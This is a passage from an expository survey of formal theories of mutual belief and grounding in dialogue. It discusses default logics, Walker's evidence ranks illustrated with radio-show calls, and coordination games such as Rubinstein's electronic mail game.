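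If persistence were a default, Bob could change his mind, but the theory would not settle whether he does. Normally his old belief persists and he adopts what he thinks Ann believes, but when these conflict, whichever default he applies first blocks the other. The theory then has one extension in which he believes it is room 1 and another in which he believes it is room 2. Appelt and Konolige add that there may even be a third in which he suspends judgment. Perrault's logic provides no way to choose between them, so Ann can't tell whether she and Bob have a mutual belief unless she can predict which conclusion he will reach.

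Perrault presented the theory as only a limited solution to belief revision, so these failures don't show that defaults are the wrong tool. Allan Ramsay makes a more basic criticism in his 1991 review of *Intentions in Communication*, the volume that contains Perrault's chapter. He objects that logics of this type require people's beliefs to be consistent, whereas people easily believe contradictory things. Bob might accept Ann's news without noticing that it conflicts with an entry in his diary, and a default that applies only after a consistency check would describe him incorrectly.

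### Putting evidence before defaults

Appelt and Konolige rank defaults to choose between those that conflict. They start from Moore's *autoepistemic* logic, which is designed for an agent that reasons about what it does and does not believe. Such an agent might accept that a bird can fly unless it believes otherwise. To use this rule, the agent has to know what it doesn't believe, but that depends partly on the rule. A theory of this kind can be circular and may have several solutions.

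Appelt and Konolige remove the circularity by dividing the agent's information into *subtheories*, with the strongest evidence at the bottom. Each subtheory inherits the conclusions of those below it. A rule may depend on a conclusion being absent from a lower subtheory, but not from its own or a higher one. As a result, the whole structure has a single set of conclusions.

Three subtheories are enough for the bird at the zoo. The lowest contains the facts that it is a bird and a penguin. The middle one contains the rule that a penguin can't fly unless the lowest subtheory shows that it can. The highest contains the rule that a bird can fly unless the middle subtheory shows that it can't. The middle subtheory implies that this bird can't fly, which blocks the highest subtheory's rule.

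For speech acts, the lowest subtheory contains the strongest evidence about what speaker and hearer believe after the utterance. The next contains two defaults:

- The speaker believes p, unless the lowest subtheory shows that she doesn't.
- The hearer believes p, unless the lowest subtheory shows that he doesn't, or that he thinks the speaker doesn't believe it, or that he thinks she didn't mean him to believe it. She may only be testing a microphone, for example.

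When Ann has no opinion about the room, the lowest subtheory contains the fact that she doesn't believe p after speaking. This blocks the speaker's default. Nothing blocks the hearer's default, so Bob believes p and Ann does not. Ann can't acquire p from Bob by belief transfer, because the hierarchy has no belief transfer rule for speakers. Appelt and Konolige intend this difference, since speaking should never change what the speaker believes about the proposition uttered.

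The solution works because the lowest subtheory contains Ann's ignorance after the utterance but not Bob's. If it contained his too, he would learn nothing. The difference is reasonable, since Ann's statement gives only Bob new evidence. But the designer chooses which ignorance persists, rather than deriving it from the logic.

The same holds for Bob's expectation that the meeting is in room 1. If the expectation is firm, the designer can put it in the lowest subtheory, where it defeats Ann's message. If it is weak, the designer can put it above the speech-act defaults, where the message defeats it. Appelt and Konolige leave this choice open because they want a framework that allows various strategies for revising beliefs.

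Higher subtheories deal with nested beliefs. Conclusions about what Ann and Bob believe become evidence for defaults about what each thinks the other believes, and these in turn support defaults at the next level. Appelt and Konolige assume for simplicity that everyone applies defaults in the same way, although they note that people may have complicated theories about how others reason. Because each level has its own default, evidence can block one level without affecting those below it. Mutual belief then requires infinitely many subtheories.

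Traum grants that Appelt and Konolige's theory is easier to implement than Perrault's and solves the problem of the self-convinced speaker, but finds it less simple. Traum also thinks it hard to tell whether the theory describes a conversation from the point of view of an ideal observer or a participant. An observer can record that Ann has no opinion about the room, but Bob can't, because then he wouldn't believe her. If the hierarchy is Bob's, it can yield only his one-sided mutual belief.

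Some later work abandons defaults. Fariñas del Cerro, Herzig, Longin and colleagues (1998), in *Belief reconstruction in cooperative dialogues*, propose a monotonic logic that assigns topics to agents, speech acts and propositions. With these topics, the logic can specify which matters a speaker is competent on and which of a hearer's beliefs survive an utterance. If a message is about where the meeting takes place, for instance, Bob's beliefs about the weather can stay as they are. This is a good way to protect unrelated beliefs, but Ann and Bob's conflicting beliefs about the room have the same topic.

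### Supposing that the other supposes it

Thomason's approach reaches every level without building a new subtheory for each. It began with Thomason (1990), in *Propagating Epistemic Coordination Through Mutual Defaults I*, and continued in a long chapter of 2000, *Modeling the Beliefs of Other Agents*. In the 2021 paper, Thomason illustrates the idea with a single axiom. If [A]φ means that Ann supposes φ, and [B]φ that Bob does, it reads:

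([A]φ and not Ab(A, B, φ)) → [A][B]φ

If Ann supposes something, and it isn't abnormal with respect to her and Bob, then she supposes that Bob supposes it too. "Supposes" stands for whatever attitude is relevant, such as believing something or accepting it for the sake of a conversation.

The axiom holds for every φ built by stacking suppositions, and for every member of the group, including Ann herself. So if Ann supposes p, she also supposes that she supposes p and that Bob supposes p, which together amount to supposing Ep. Applying the axiom to each of these two suppositions gives her EEp, applying it again gives her EEEp, and so on.

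This is a default because of how the logic treats Ab. The logic minimizes abnormalities, so it counts something as abnormal only if there is reason to. When Ann has no such reason, the minimum is zero, so every instance of the axiom applies and all the levels follow at once. She doesn't have to confirm that one level is normal before relying on the next.

Every conclusion in the series is about what Ann supposes, including what she supposes Bob supposes, so the axiom yields a one-sided mutual belief. If the channel loses her message, Bob hears nothing, but she may still suppose that they mutually believe p. If the message arrives and Bob applies the same axiom to p, he forms a matching one-sided belief, and together they have a mutual belief.

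Thomason calls the one-sided result "more attainable and just as good". It is just as good for explaining what Ann does, because she can act only on her own view of the situation, but not for explaining whether she and Bob meet, which also depends on him.

Taken literally, the axiom has people attribute far too many of their own beliefs to others. If Ann believes she has a dentist's appointment at four, then under the axiom she supposes that Bob believes it too, unless she classifies the appointment as abnormal. Most of what anyone believes is private in this way, so the exceptions would outnumber the normal cases. In *My beliefs about your beliefs*, Van Ditmarsch and Labuschagne (2007) model agents who think that others' beliefs are exactly like their own, but also agents who make the more limited assumption that others' beliefs are partly like their own.

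Thomason suggests restricting the attitude instead. Members of a group can form a special kind of supposition for the purpose at hand, which each agent holds only if there is reason to think that the others hold it too. Ann's appointment is not among these suppositions, because she has no reason to think that it is part of her conversation with Bob. With this restriction, the axiom needs far fewer exceptions.

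This does not explain what two people can take as common ground before either has spoken. To explain that, Thomason assumes that people remember facts along with the circumstances in which they learned them. Someone who grew up in Chicago and loves opera has some memories labeled as things that natives of Chicago know, and others labeled as things that opera fans know. When he meets a stranger who is both, he can use the two labels to select facts and start the conversation with those as common ground. Asher and Lascarides's derivation of mutual belief from shared commitments had no comparable starting point.

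### What counts as abnormal

Thomason counts any cue in a conversation that the other person hasn't heard or understood as an abnormality, such as a truck drowning out Ann's words or a blank look on Bob's face. In *The Repair of Speech Act Misunderstandings by Abductive Inference*, McRoy and Hirst describe a similar practice, in which people have expectations about how a conversation will go and presume that they have understood each other if they notice nothing unusual. If Bob replies to Ann's message by asking who has the key to room 1, his reply is a cue that something went wrong.

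Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs treat Bob's "OK" as evidence that he heard and accepted what Ann said. If mutual belief is the default, she would suppose this even if he said nothing. His acknowledgement matters instead because, if he usually gives one, its absence is unusual and may give her a reason to doubt. Silence can be normal from a partner who rarely answers.

The axiom handles failures at higher levels in the same way. In the story of the blue pencil mark, Ann secretly watches Bob find her correction to the newspaper. She supposes that the film is *Monkey Business*, that Bob supposes so, and that he supposes that she does. By the axiom, she would next suppose that Bob supposes that she supposes that he has the right film in mind. But she knows that he doesn't suppose this, because he doesn't know she was watching. This is an abnormality at depth four, and it leaves the first three levels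 in place.

The story illustrates Thomason's objection to Lewis, that a series of nested beliefs can hold up to some level and fail at the next. But the axiom applies to each nested supposition separately, so blocking the one at depth four doesn't by itself block the one at depth five. A further assumption is needed to specify that Bob's ignorance of being watched affects the higher levels too. Thomason says that each application needs its own theory of abnormality but doesn't provide one for conversation. Without it, the axiom predicts mutual belief when all goes well, but not how much of it survives when something goes wrong.

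### The accountant's email

In Thomason's example of the email to an accountant, the sender's belief that it arrived is itself a default, since nothing about the message was unusual. The sender loses this belief under the threat of a fine and regains it when the deadline moves. Thomason calls the loss *subtractive* risk sensitivity and the return *additive* risk sensitivity. The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who proposed in 1956 that people may adjust their standards for an acceptable solution while deliberating.

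Expected utility can explain the same behavior without any change of belief. Suppose that one email in a hundred goes unread, and that asking for confirmation is a dollar's worth of trouble for the sender. If an unread email would cause $20 worth of inconvenience, the expected loss is 20 cents, so asking isn't worthwhile. If it would lead to a $5,000 fine, the expected loss is $50, and the sender should ask. Once the deadline moves, the loss from an unread email is $20 again, and asking is no longer worthwhile. The sender's behavior changes twice, as in Thomason's story, but the probability that the email was read stays at 99 percent.

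Thomason allows in a footnote that a risk-sensitive belief may be a rough, non-numerical substitute for such a calculation. On that interpretation, the sender acts the same way under both explanations but reasons differently.

They would disagree about behavior when small risks add up. Suppose the sender has emailed twenty people for documents and will pay a single $50 fine if any of the emails goes unread. The sender can check with all twenty at once for $2 worth of trouble. Each email carries an expected loss of only 50 cents, so a sender who decides what to believe about one email at a time will believe that each arrived, conclude that they all did, and not check. But if the emails fail independently, the chance that at least one went unread is about 18 percent. The expected loss is then about $9, so a sender who calculates it will check.

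Thomason's paper contains no case of this kind. Thomason also warns that it may be hard to tell in practice whether people acted on a belief, a hope or a probability, since they tend to rationalize their decisions afterward. The email therefore shows what risk-sensitive belief would look like, but it isn't evidence that people have such beliefs rather than stable probabilities.

It is also unclear how risk fits into the axiom. Ab depends on two agents and a proposition, not on what is at stake, and a fine doesn't make it any less normal for an email to arrive. If high stakes counted as an abnormality, Ann would need to know Bob's stakes as well as her own. Suppose he is bringing a large sum of cash to the meeting. He may then stop taking room 2 for granted, although nothing in their exchange has gone wrong. Ann, who has little to lose and has noticed nothing unusual, will go on supposing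 that he supposes it.

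## Mutual belief ranked by its evidence

On the default view, Ann believes that Bob has her message until something suggests otherwise. Her belief is the same whether he stays silent for an hour or writes back "So we'll be next to the kitchen", although the reply is much better evidence. She could represent the difference with a probability, but it is simpler to rank the kinds of evidence and hold each mutual belief only as firmly as its evidence allows.

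Walker (1992), in *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue*, uses five ranks:

hypothesis < default < inference < linguistic < physical

A hypothesis has no evidence behind it. A default is what normally holds, and an inference follows from what people have already said. Linguistic evidence comes from an utterance, and physical evidence from the speakers' shared surroundings. Stronger evidence can defeat weaker evidence, so a remark from Bob can overturn something Ann had only inferred. The scale ranks the types of evidence but doesn't specify how much stronger an utterance is than a default.

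Walker starts from Lewis's three conditions for common knowledge and takes what the participants have said so far as the open situation.

### What being understood depends on

Suppose Ann tells Bob that the meeting is in room 2. In Walker's model, they mutually believe that he understood her on four assumptions:

1. *Copresence*: Ann and Bob were both there for the utterance.
2. *Attention*: Bob was attending to it.
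3. *Hearing*: he heard the words correctly.
4. *Meaning*: he recognized what she meant by them.

If Ann also wanted him to draw a conclusion, such as that he should take the stairs, a fifth assumption is that he drew it.

Each assumption has its own rank. When Ann has just finished speaking, all of them are hypotheses, however clearly she spoke. Bob's next utterance then raises them by different amounts, depending on what kind of reply it is:

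| Bob's reply | Linguistic evidence for | Default evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Any reply that continues the conversation | copresence | attention, hearing, meaning, conclusion |
| A prompt, such as "uh huh" | copresence, attention | hearing, meaning, conclusion |
| A repetition | copresence, attention, hearing | meaning, conclusion |
| A paraphrase | copresence, attention, hearing, meaning | conclusion |
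| The conclusion itself | all five | none |

Walker assumes that a belief is only as strong as the weakest assumption behind it, so the belief that Bob understood has the rank of its lowest-ranked assumption. This gives acknowledgements the function that Traum found missing from Perrault's theory.

### Two calls to a radio show

Walker's examples come from *Speaking of Your Money*, a Philadelphia radio show on which the host, Harry, gave callers financial advice. A caller named Ray wants to claim his 85-year-old mother as a dependent on his taxes. He asks whether the roughly $3,000 she gets from a certificate of deposit rules her out. Harry says, "Yes it does." Ray says, "It does," and Harry adds, "Yup, that knocks her out."

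Ray's repetition is linguistic evidence that he was listening and heard the words. But a caller could repeat "it does" and still be wrong about what Harry meant by it, so the assumption about meaning rises only to a default. By the weakest-link rule, the belief that Ray understood is therefore also a default. Harry's "that knocks her out" doesn't change this, because it shows how Harry took Ray's "It does", and only Ray can give evidence of how he took Harry's answer.

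In another call, Harry asks whether there are any other children besides the caller's wife. The caller says "No", and Harry replies, "Your wife is an only child." Here the question is whether Harry understood the caller. To produce his reply, he had to combine the "No" with his own question rather than just repeat it, so the reply shows which proposition he took the caller to be expressing. All four assumptions now have linguistic evidence, and so does the belief that Harry understood.

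Ray's repetition in the first call gave good evidence of hearing, but under the weakest-link rule, the belief as a whole has the same rank it would have had if Ray had said "uh huh" or given any other relevant reply. The repetition makes a difference only if someone later questions whether Ray heard.

A third call involves the fifth assumption. Harry explains that individual retirement accounts were available only to people without a pension plan, and a caller named Joe says that his employer has one. It follows that Joe wasn't eligible. Even before Harry states this conclusion, there is evidence that he has drawn it, and that evidence is of the middle rank, inference. When Harry says "Then you're not eligible for eighty one", the evidence becomes linguistic.

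### Saying what both already know

When Ray says "It does", he tells Harry only what Harry has just said. Such remarks are pointless if a proposition is either in the common ground or not, and Stalnaker described asserting what is already presupposed as trying to do something already done. If mutual beliefs are ranked by their evidence, these remarks are useful because they can improve the evidence for a belief without changing its content.

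Walker found 171 redundant utterances in 24 of the calls, which contain 976 turns. Speakers repeat the other person in about half of these and themselves in the other half. Only about 30 percent fit the pattern of the two calls above, in which someone immediately restates what the other has said. Others serve different purposes. Harry advises a caller, Jane, to take a lump sum instead of an annuity of $125.45 a month, and adds that she is "only getting 1500 a year". Jane could easily have worked this out, but the yearly figure gives her a reason to take his advice.

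Most of the repetitions don't seem to be questions. Only 28 of the 171 end with the rising pitch of a question, and although the other speaker affirms 50 of them, nobody denies one. Walker argues that they aren't a way to avoid silence on the radio either, because redundant utterances also occur off the air and don't come with the pauses and "uh"s typical of stalling.

These replies count against the alternatives more than they support Walker's explanation. Walker (1996), in *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference*, reports that the sound on the show was clear and that there is no example of a caller mishearing Harry. This weakens the explanation, because callers had little reason to prove that they had heard him. The counts weaken it too. Of 93 redundant utterances that directly follow the other speaker's, 54 are repetitions and only 15 are paraphrases,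 though paraphrases are better evidence of understanding. Walker concedes that a repetition can strengthen a mutual belief even if the speaker chose it for another reason. It may also be a way to get the other person to say more. The model is therefore more convincing about what Harry can infer from "It does" than about why Ray said it.

### From understanding to acceptance

A hearer can understand a proposal and still reject it. Harry suggests that a caller named Ruth put $15,000 into a two-and-a-half-year certificate. She checks the amount and the term with him, and when he confirms them she says, "Gee. Not at my age."

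Walker's 1996 version of the model therefore adds acceptance to the list of assumptions and keeps only the ranks of hypothesis, default and linguistic evidence. A repetition or paraphrase is linguistic evidence that the hearer understood, but it raises acceptance only to a default. To state acceptance outright, the hearer has to say something like "I agree".

Silence can also raise acceptance to a default, because of what Walker calls the collaborative principle. It requires participants to give evidence of a disagreement as soon as they detect it, so that nobody builds on a belief that will later have to be dropped. Ruth's first chance to object comes right after Harry's proposal. If she says nothing about it or moves on to her next question, he can conclude by default that she accepts. This inference requires that the listener had a chance to object, so Ann can't treat silence over the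 unreliable channel as consent. Bob may not have received her message.

The ranks also resolve a conflict that a theory with a single kind of default can't. Suppose one person says "There's a man in the garage" and the other replies "There's something in the garage." The reply follows logically from the first statement, yet it is a rejection. A hearer who agreed would have no reason to weaken "a man" to "something", so the speaker infers by default that the hearer doesn't accept that it is a man. Perrault's theory also has a default that hearers believe what they are told, and it has no way to choose between the two defaults. In Walker's theory, the hearer's acceptance is still a hypothesis when the reply comes, so the default inference of rejection overrides it. Walker notes that the three ranks could serve as levels in Appelt and Konolige's hierarchy.

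### Galliers's ordering

Walker's ranking draws on Clark and Marshall and on a theory of belief revision by Julia Galliers. Galliers (1990), in *Belief revision and a theory of communication*, connects the strength of a belief with how well it persists when challenged. Cawsey, Galliers and colleagues (1992), in *Automating the librarian*, built the theory into a simple program that helps a reader search for literature. They describe beliefs as "certain but variably corrigible", meaning that the program holds all its beliefs outright but gives some up more readily than others.

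Their ordering, from strongest to weakest, is as follows:

1. clear perception
2. definite statements by others, and specific assumptions
3. unclear perception
4. tentative statements by others, and general defaults
5. values, such as ethical or social ones
6. hypotheses

Walker's scale ranks everything people say above every default. Galliers's scale lets a default rank as high as a tentative remark, and one of the examples suggests that this is an improvement. A woman goes to collect her car from a garage and expects, by default, to pay for the repair. The assistant says he doesn't think there is anything to pay. His remark has the same rank as her default, and the theory makes the smallest change when other considerations are equal, so she still expects a bill. She then asks the proprietor, who says definitely that there is nothing to pay. That statement outranks the default, so she drops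 it. On Walker's scale, the assistant's remark would have been enough to make her drop the default, and she would have had less reason to ask the proprietor.

In Galliers's theory, when new information conflicts with old, the program first prefers the set of beliefs that gives additional support to the most core beliefs. It compares evidence ranks only if this leaves a tie, and the size of the change only if the ranks also tie. The program doesn't rank conclusions, because Cawsey and colleagues saw no obvious way to calculate a rank from several different ones. Walker's weakest-link rule provides one. Logan, Reece and colleagues later tested a fuller system and found that the theory could capture how readers and librarians interact, though some of its features "presented problems".

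### Going along with something

Two degrees of belief may be enough for some purposes. Al-Raheb (2006), in *DRT Representation of Degrees of Belief*, separates weak *acceptance* from strong *belief*. When a customer books a flight for "my wife", the booking agent can accept that the wife exists without believing it. But someone who hears for the first time that Peter has a son, and agrees to buy the boy a christening present, must believe that the son exists.

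The strength of a hearer's feedback determines whether a speaker can conclude that the hearer believes a statement or only accepts it. If the hearer answers "Mary loves John" with "aha", or doesn't answer at all, the speaker can conclude that the hearer accepts it. Al-Raheb counts both responses as weak positive feedback, but notes that the hearer may just be too polite to disagree. "I couldn't agree more!" is strong feedback and shows belief. Content that is only accepted at first can come to be believed as the conversation goes on.

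This is close to Walker's default acceptance but measures something slightly different. The booking agent's attitude is weak because he doesn't need a stronger one, and it would stay weak even if he had excellent evidence that the customer was married. Al-Raheb's two strengths therefore combine how good the evidence is with how much the hearer has to do based on it. They also don't distinguish repeating from paraphrasing. Al-Raheb treats mutual belief as established once both people believe something and each believes that the other does. Ann and Bob meet that test in the story of the blue pencil mark, but her question can still fail there.

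Most models of grounding recognize three states, in which material is ungrounded, on its way to being grounded, or grounded well enough. Antonio Roque and David Traum's Degrees of Grounding model, from 2008, describes in more detail how far material has entered the common ground, using the types of evidence that people give of having understood. When Roque and Traum used the model in a virtual human, a computer character that people can talk to, several measures improved, including how appropriate its responses were. So the extra degrees can be useful to a machine, whether or not people keep track of them.

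### How strong is a chain?

Under the weakest-link rule, a belief that depends on ten defaults has the same rank as a belief that depends on one, whereas the probabilities of ten independent assumptions would multiply.

The rule can even put beliefs in the wrong order. Suppose linguistic evidence is right 97 percent of the time and defaults are right 90 percent. A conclusion that needs ten independent pieces of linguistic evidence is then right about 74 percent of the time, but it outranks a conclusion that needs a single default. If the two conflict, the rule keeps the one more likely to be false.

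The philosopher John Pollock accepts the rule anyway. In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001), he points out that if justification worked like probability, nobody could use a hundred independent premises together, since if each has a probability of 0.99, the probability that all are true is only 0.37. Yet an engineer will calculate the size of a girder from a hundred measurements without hesitating. Pollock concludes that deduction from justified premises must give a justified conclusion, however many premises there are.

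The example is less persuasive than it looks. Engineers allow a margin for error, so a girder can be safe even if several measurements are slightly off. Ann and Bob's plan has no such margin, because they will miss each other if they are wrong about the room, the day or the time.

However, the weakest-link rule suits Walker's original purpose, understanding a single utterance. The assumptions behind that understanding aren't independent, since Bob can't normally recognize what Ann meant without hearing her, or hear her correctly without attending. Suppose the chance that he attends is 0.99, that he hears correctly 0.97, and that he recognizes her meaning 0.9. If he recognizes her meaning, he has also attended and heard correctly, so the chance of all three is 0.9, the lowest of the three numbers. Multiplying them would give 0.86, which is too low. The rule becomes unreliable when a belief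 depends on several utterances that can go wrong separately.

A similar question arises when several pieces of evidence support the same assumption. If Bob repeats the room number today and again tomorrow, Ann seems to have better evidence that he heard it, but both repetitions count as linguistic evidence on Walker's scale. Pollock also denies that separate reasons for a belief add up. If Brown and Smith both report that a president has been assassinated, their agreement is normally reassuring. But it would be a reason for doubt in a community where people confirmed each other's stories mainly when the stories were made up. According to Pollock, the listener has a single reason here, which depends on how often such joint reports are true. That answer is sensible, but it requires a probability, which a ranking alone can't provide.

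### Doing without numbers

The main benefit of ranks is that nobody has to estimate probabilities. Harry doesn't know how often callers who say "It does" have misunderstood him, but he can easily tell a repetition from a paraphrase. The weakest-link rule also lets Ann combine mutual beliefs as freely as she could on the all-or-nothing view, since a combination ranks no lower than its weakest part.

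Ranks also distinguish having no evidence from having evidence against. The philosopher Konstantin Genin describes an older tradition, traced by L. Jonathan Cohen to Francis Bacon, in which the scale of belief runs from no evidence to proof. Zero on this scale means no conviction either way, whereas a probability of zero means complete conviction that something is false. Walker's hypotheses are near the bottom of such a scale. Just after sending her message, Ann has no evidence of how Bob took it, and she can record this without choosing a number.

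Walker's model ranks each assumption separately, so it also shows which one to check. After Ray's repetition, the weakest assumption is the one about what Ray took Harry to mean, so Harry would waste time by asking whether Ray heard him. Harry couldn't work this out from a single probability of 0.9 that Ray understood, but he could from separate probabilities for the assumptions.

A bare ranking is least adequate when the evidence is mixed. Suppose Bob says "uh huh" but looks slightly puzzled. The puzzled look either outranks Ann's evidence that he understood or leaves it untouched. Pollock once held that weak counterevidence has no effect, but he later changed his mind because of lotteries. If one ticket is far less likely to win than any other, it is reasonable to conclude that it will lose. If the other tickets are nearly as unlikely to win, that conclusion is less secure, even though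 the ticket's own chance is the same. Pollock therefore subtracts the strength of the counterevidence from the strength of the evidence. This requires numbers, and a ranking has none, so it can't determine how much linguistic evidence remains after a default is subtracted from it.

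## Whether agents can coordinate without certainty

Suppose a meeting might move to room 2, and if it does, two people must carry a heavy table there. The meeting moves half the time, and only Ann hears about it directly. If it has moved and both she and Bob turn up to carry the table, each gains 1. Anyone who turns up alone, or when the meeting hasn't moved, loses 2. Anyone who stays away gets 0.

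An agent who assigns probability q to success has an expected payoff of q − 2(1 − q), or 3q − 2, from turning up, which is better than staying away only if q is above 2/3. Halpern and Moses's theorem is about generals who refuse any risk of attacking alone, whereas Ann and Bob will take a risk if success is likely enough.

### One message and no reply

When the meeting moves, Ann sends Bob a message over the channel that loses one message in ten, and he can't reply. Suppose she turns up whenever the meeting has moved, and he turns up whenever he gets her message. Ann's chance of success is then 0.9, so her expected payoff is 0.7. If Bob gets the message, he is certain that the meeting has moved and that Ann will turn up, so his expected payoff is 1. If he hears nothing, the chance that the meeting hasn't moved is 10/11, so he stays away.

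This plan is an *equilibrium* because neither Ann nor Bob could do better by departing from it while the other keeps to it. In *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, Morris and Shin (1996) describe the same solution for two generals with one messenger. With Ann and Bob's payoffs, the plan works as long as the channel loses fewer than one message in three. When the meeting moves, however, the plan leaves Ann alone beside the table one time in ten.

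Staying away is also an equilibrium, because if each expects the other not to come, neither should come. Thomason points out that calculation may not settle what to expect. If Ann and Bob reason alike, Ann can predict what Bob will do by asking what she would do in his place. But the answer depends on how likely Bob thinks she is to come, and since they reason alike, that is the same probability she was trying to work out.

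Abram Demski, in *Contra Common Knowledge*, suggests that a message can be enough for two people to coordinate if it states what the sender will do. If Ann writes "I'll be in room 2 at noon", she has every reason to mean it, and Bob has no particular reason to doubt her. He can still go if he doubts her a little, since he needs to be only two-thirds sure she'll be there.

### Acknowledgements without end

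*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes a case in which replies make coordination much harder. When the meeting moves, Ann's computer sends a message to Bob's. Each computer automatically confirms everything it receives, including confirmations, until the channel loses a message. Ann and Bob then see how many messages their own computers have sent, and decide whether to turn up.

| Messages sent in total | What happened | Totals Ann can't rule out | Totals Bob can't rule out |
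|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The meeting hasn't moved | 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | Ann's message got lost | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | Bob's reply got lost | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | Ann's confirmation got lost | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| 4 | Bob's next confirmation got lost | 3, 4 | 4, 5 |

If someone is still waiting for a reply, either the channel lost their last message, with probability 0.1, or it delivered that message and lost the reply, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Given that one of these happened, the probability that their own message was lost is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. For a loss rate of ε, this probability is 1/(2 − ε), which is always above one half, however reliable the channel is.

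The rest follows by induction:

1. If Ann has no news of a move, the meeting hasn't moved, and she stays away.
2. If Bob has no message, he gives 10/11 to the meeting's not having moved. Even if Ann were sure to come in the remaining case, he could expect only −19/11 from turning up, so he stays away.
3. If Ann has sent one message and heard nothing, she gives 10/19 to its having got lost, and then Bob stays away by step 2. Her chance of success is at most 9/19. She can expect −11/19 at best, so she stays away.
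4. If Bob has sent one reply and heard nothing, he gives 10/19 to its having got lost, and then Ann stays away by step 3. So he stays away too.

The same argument applies to every later row. The chance of success never exceeds 9/19, or about 0.47, but turning up requires a chance of at least 2/3, so nobody ever moves the table, even after a thousand messages. Reducing the penalty from 2 to 1 wouldn't help, because turning up would still require a chance of at least 1/2.

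Morris and Shin call this a foolish way to communicate, and two people who could choose would do better with a single message. But the problem extends beyond automatic replies. Morris (2000) shows in *Faulty Communication* that the result also holds with more realistic timing, and in groups of more than two who meet publicly but never all together. It may even hold when people choose whether to send a message.

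### Why the extra messages hurt

If Bob has no way to reply, Ann remains 90 percent sure that he has her message when she hears nothing back. If his computer automatically replies to every message it receives, hearing nothing lowers her confidence to 47 percent, because either her message or the reply must have been lost. A reply would remove her doubt, but Bob wouldn't know whether it had reached her. However many messages they exchange, whoever sends the last one can't be sure it arrived.

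Morris's example of the randomly chosen whole number, in which extra information destroys common p-belief, has the same structure. If the number is how many messages were sent in total, the two people in the example learn what Ann's and Bob's columns in the table show.

The table also shows why common p-belief fails. Common p-belief requires an evident event, which is one that everyone p-believes whenever it is true. An event that could support a common belief that the meeting has moved can't include a total of 0, where Ann knows that the meeting hasn't moved, so it has some lowest total above 0. At that total, either Ann or Bob can't rule out the next lower total and thinks it more likely, so that person gives the event a probability below one half. The news is therefore never common p-belief when p is one half or more. Each delivered message still adds a level of knowledge, but nested knowledge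 can reach any finite depth without there being such an evident event. The single message without a reply gives Ann and Bob less nested knowledge, but it does give them common 0.9-belief.

Ann and Bob could avoid this problem by agreeing beforehand to ignore the replies. They would then be back in the one-message game, as Morris and Shin's generals are if they can be relied on to follow orders. But when Ann hears nothing back, she has a good reason to break the agreement, because her expected payoff from turning up is now −11/19 even if Bob keeps to it.

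She would keep to it, however, if she also suffered when Bob turned up alone, as in payoffs that Morris and Shin consider. Suppose that both lose 2 when the meeting has moved and only one of them comes. Ann, having heard nothing, still expects −11/19 from going, but she expects −18/19 from staying away, because Bob may be waiting for her. She now needs only a 2/5 chance of success, and hers is 9/19, so she goes. The collapse therefore depends on partners who don't mind letting each other down, so it models wary strangers better than a team.

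Limiting the number of messages would also help. If Bob's computer may reply once and Ann's may not confirm, Bob learns nothing from Ann's silence, and he stays 90 percent sure that she has his reply. Both can then turn up if both messages arrive, which happens 81 percent of the time, still less than the 90 percent they would manage with no reply.

### How much common belief is enough

In this game, Ann and Bob can both act on the news if it is common p-belief with p at least 5/6. Each of them can follow the rule of turning up whenever they p-believe that the news is common p-belief. If the news is common p-belief, both of them p-believe that it is, so both turn up.

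This plan must also be worth following. When Ann turns up, she gives a probability of at least p to the news being common p-belief, and therefore to Bob's turning up. She also gives at least p to the news itself. Her doubts about Bob and the news can add up, so her probability for both together could be as low as 2p − 1. Turning up is worthwhile if 2p − 1 is at least 2/3, that is, if p is at least 5/6. There may be other cases in which one of them would gain by turning up, but adding these to the plan only gives the other more reason to come.

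With the single message, Ann knows that the meeting has moved and is unsure only about Bob, so 2/3 is enough. The 5/6 figure allows for the worst case, in which she might be wrong about the news or about Bob, but not both at once.

If each agent knows the other's plan, the two still need some degree of common belief to coordinate. An agent who turns up must assign success a probability of at least 2/3. So whenever they succeed, both assign it at least that probability, which makes success a 2/3-evident event. They can succeed only if the news is true, so the news is common 2/3-belief whenever they succeed. This explains why coordination fails in the electronic mail game, where messages never produce common belief even to degree 1/2.

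The positive result holds for games with a finite number of options, but Morris and Shin show how it can fail when people choose from a continuous range. For example, two friends want to meet on a street that runs from an open-air bar at 0 to a restaurant at 1. They prefer to meet at the bar in dry weather and at the restaurant in wet weather, and both lose more the further apart they end up. One lives there and sees the weather. The other relies on a forecast that is right, say, 90 percent of the time, so the weather is always common 0.9-belief.

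Suppose the resident plans to stand at 0 when it is dry and at 1 when it is wet. The visitor, hedging against a wrong forecast, does best at 0.1 after a dry forecast and 0.9 after a wet one. The resident should then move to 0.18 and 0.82. Each adjustment shrinks the gap between the dry and wet positions by a fifth, until both friends go to the middle of the street whatever the weather. Any imperfect forecast leads to the same result, though more slowly if it is more accurate.

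Morris and Shin conclude that conventions such as languages may be especially hard to establish without common knowledge. This worry seems exaggerated for most dialogue, because choosing a word is usually more like choosing between two rooms than choosing a point on a street. If two friends trying to meet could go only to the bar or the restaurant, a 90 percent forecast of each other's choice would serve them well.

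### What people do

In the laboratory, people who are new to the electronic mail game usually act. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, discusses an experiment, reported by Colin Camerer in 2003, in which people played a version of the game several times with changing partners and a limit on the number of messages. The more messages they received, the more of them acted. In the early rounds very few held back, and nobody did after six or more messages. But over later rounds people waited for more and more messages before acting, until the number they required exceeded the limit and coordination became impossible.

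The early rounds are clear evidence that people don't begin with the induction. The later rounds are weaker evidence that they learn it, because the limit changed the game so that acting after enough messages can be an equilibrium. Strzalecki notes that people behaved differently in experiments on similar coordination games.

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, compared different depths of knowledge directly. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In one scenario, participants played a baker deciding whether to make hot dog buns, which made sense only if the butcher made hot dogs. All of them learned that day's hot dog price, but they learned different things about the butcher:

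- With *private knowledge*, a messenger gave them the price and they had no information about what the butcher knew.
- With *shared knowledge*, of which there were two versions, the messenger also told them something about the butcher's knowledge. In the deeper version, the butcher knew that they knew the price, but not that they knew that he did.
- With *common knowledge*, a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

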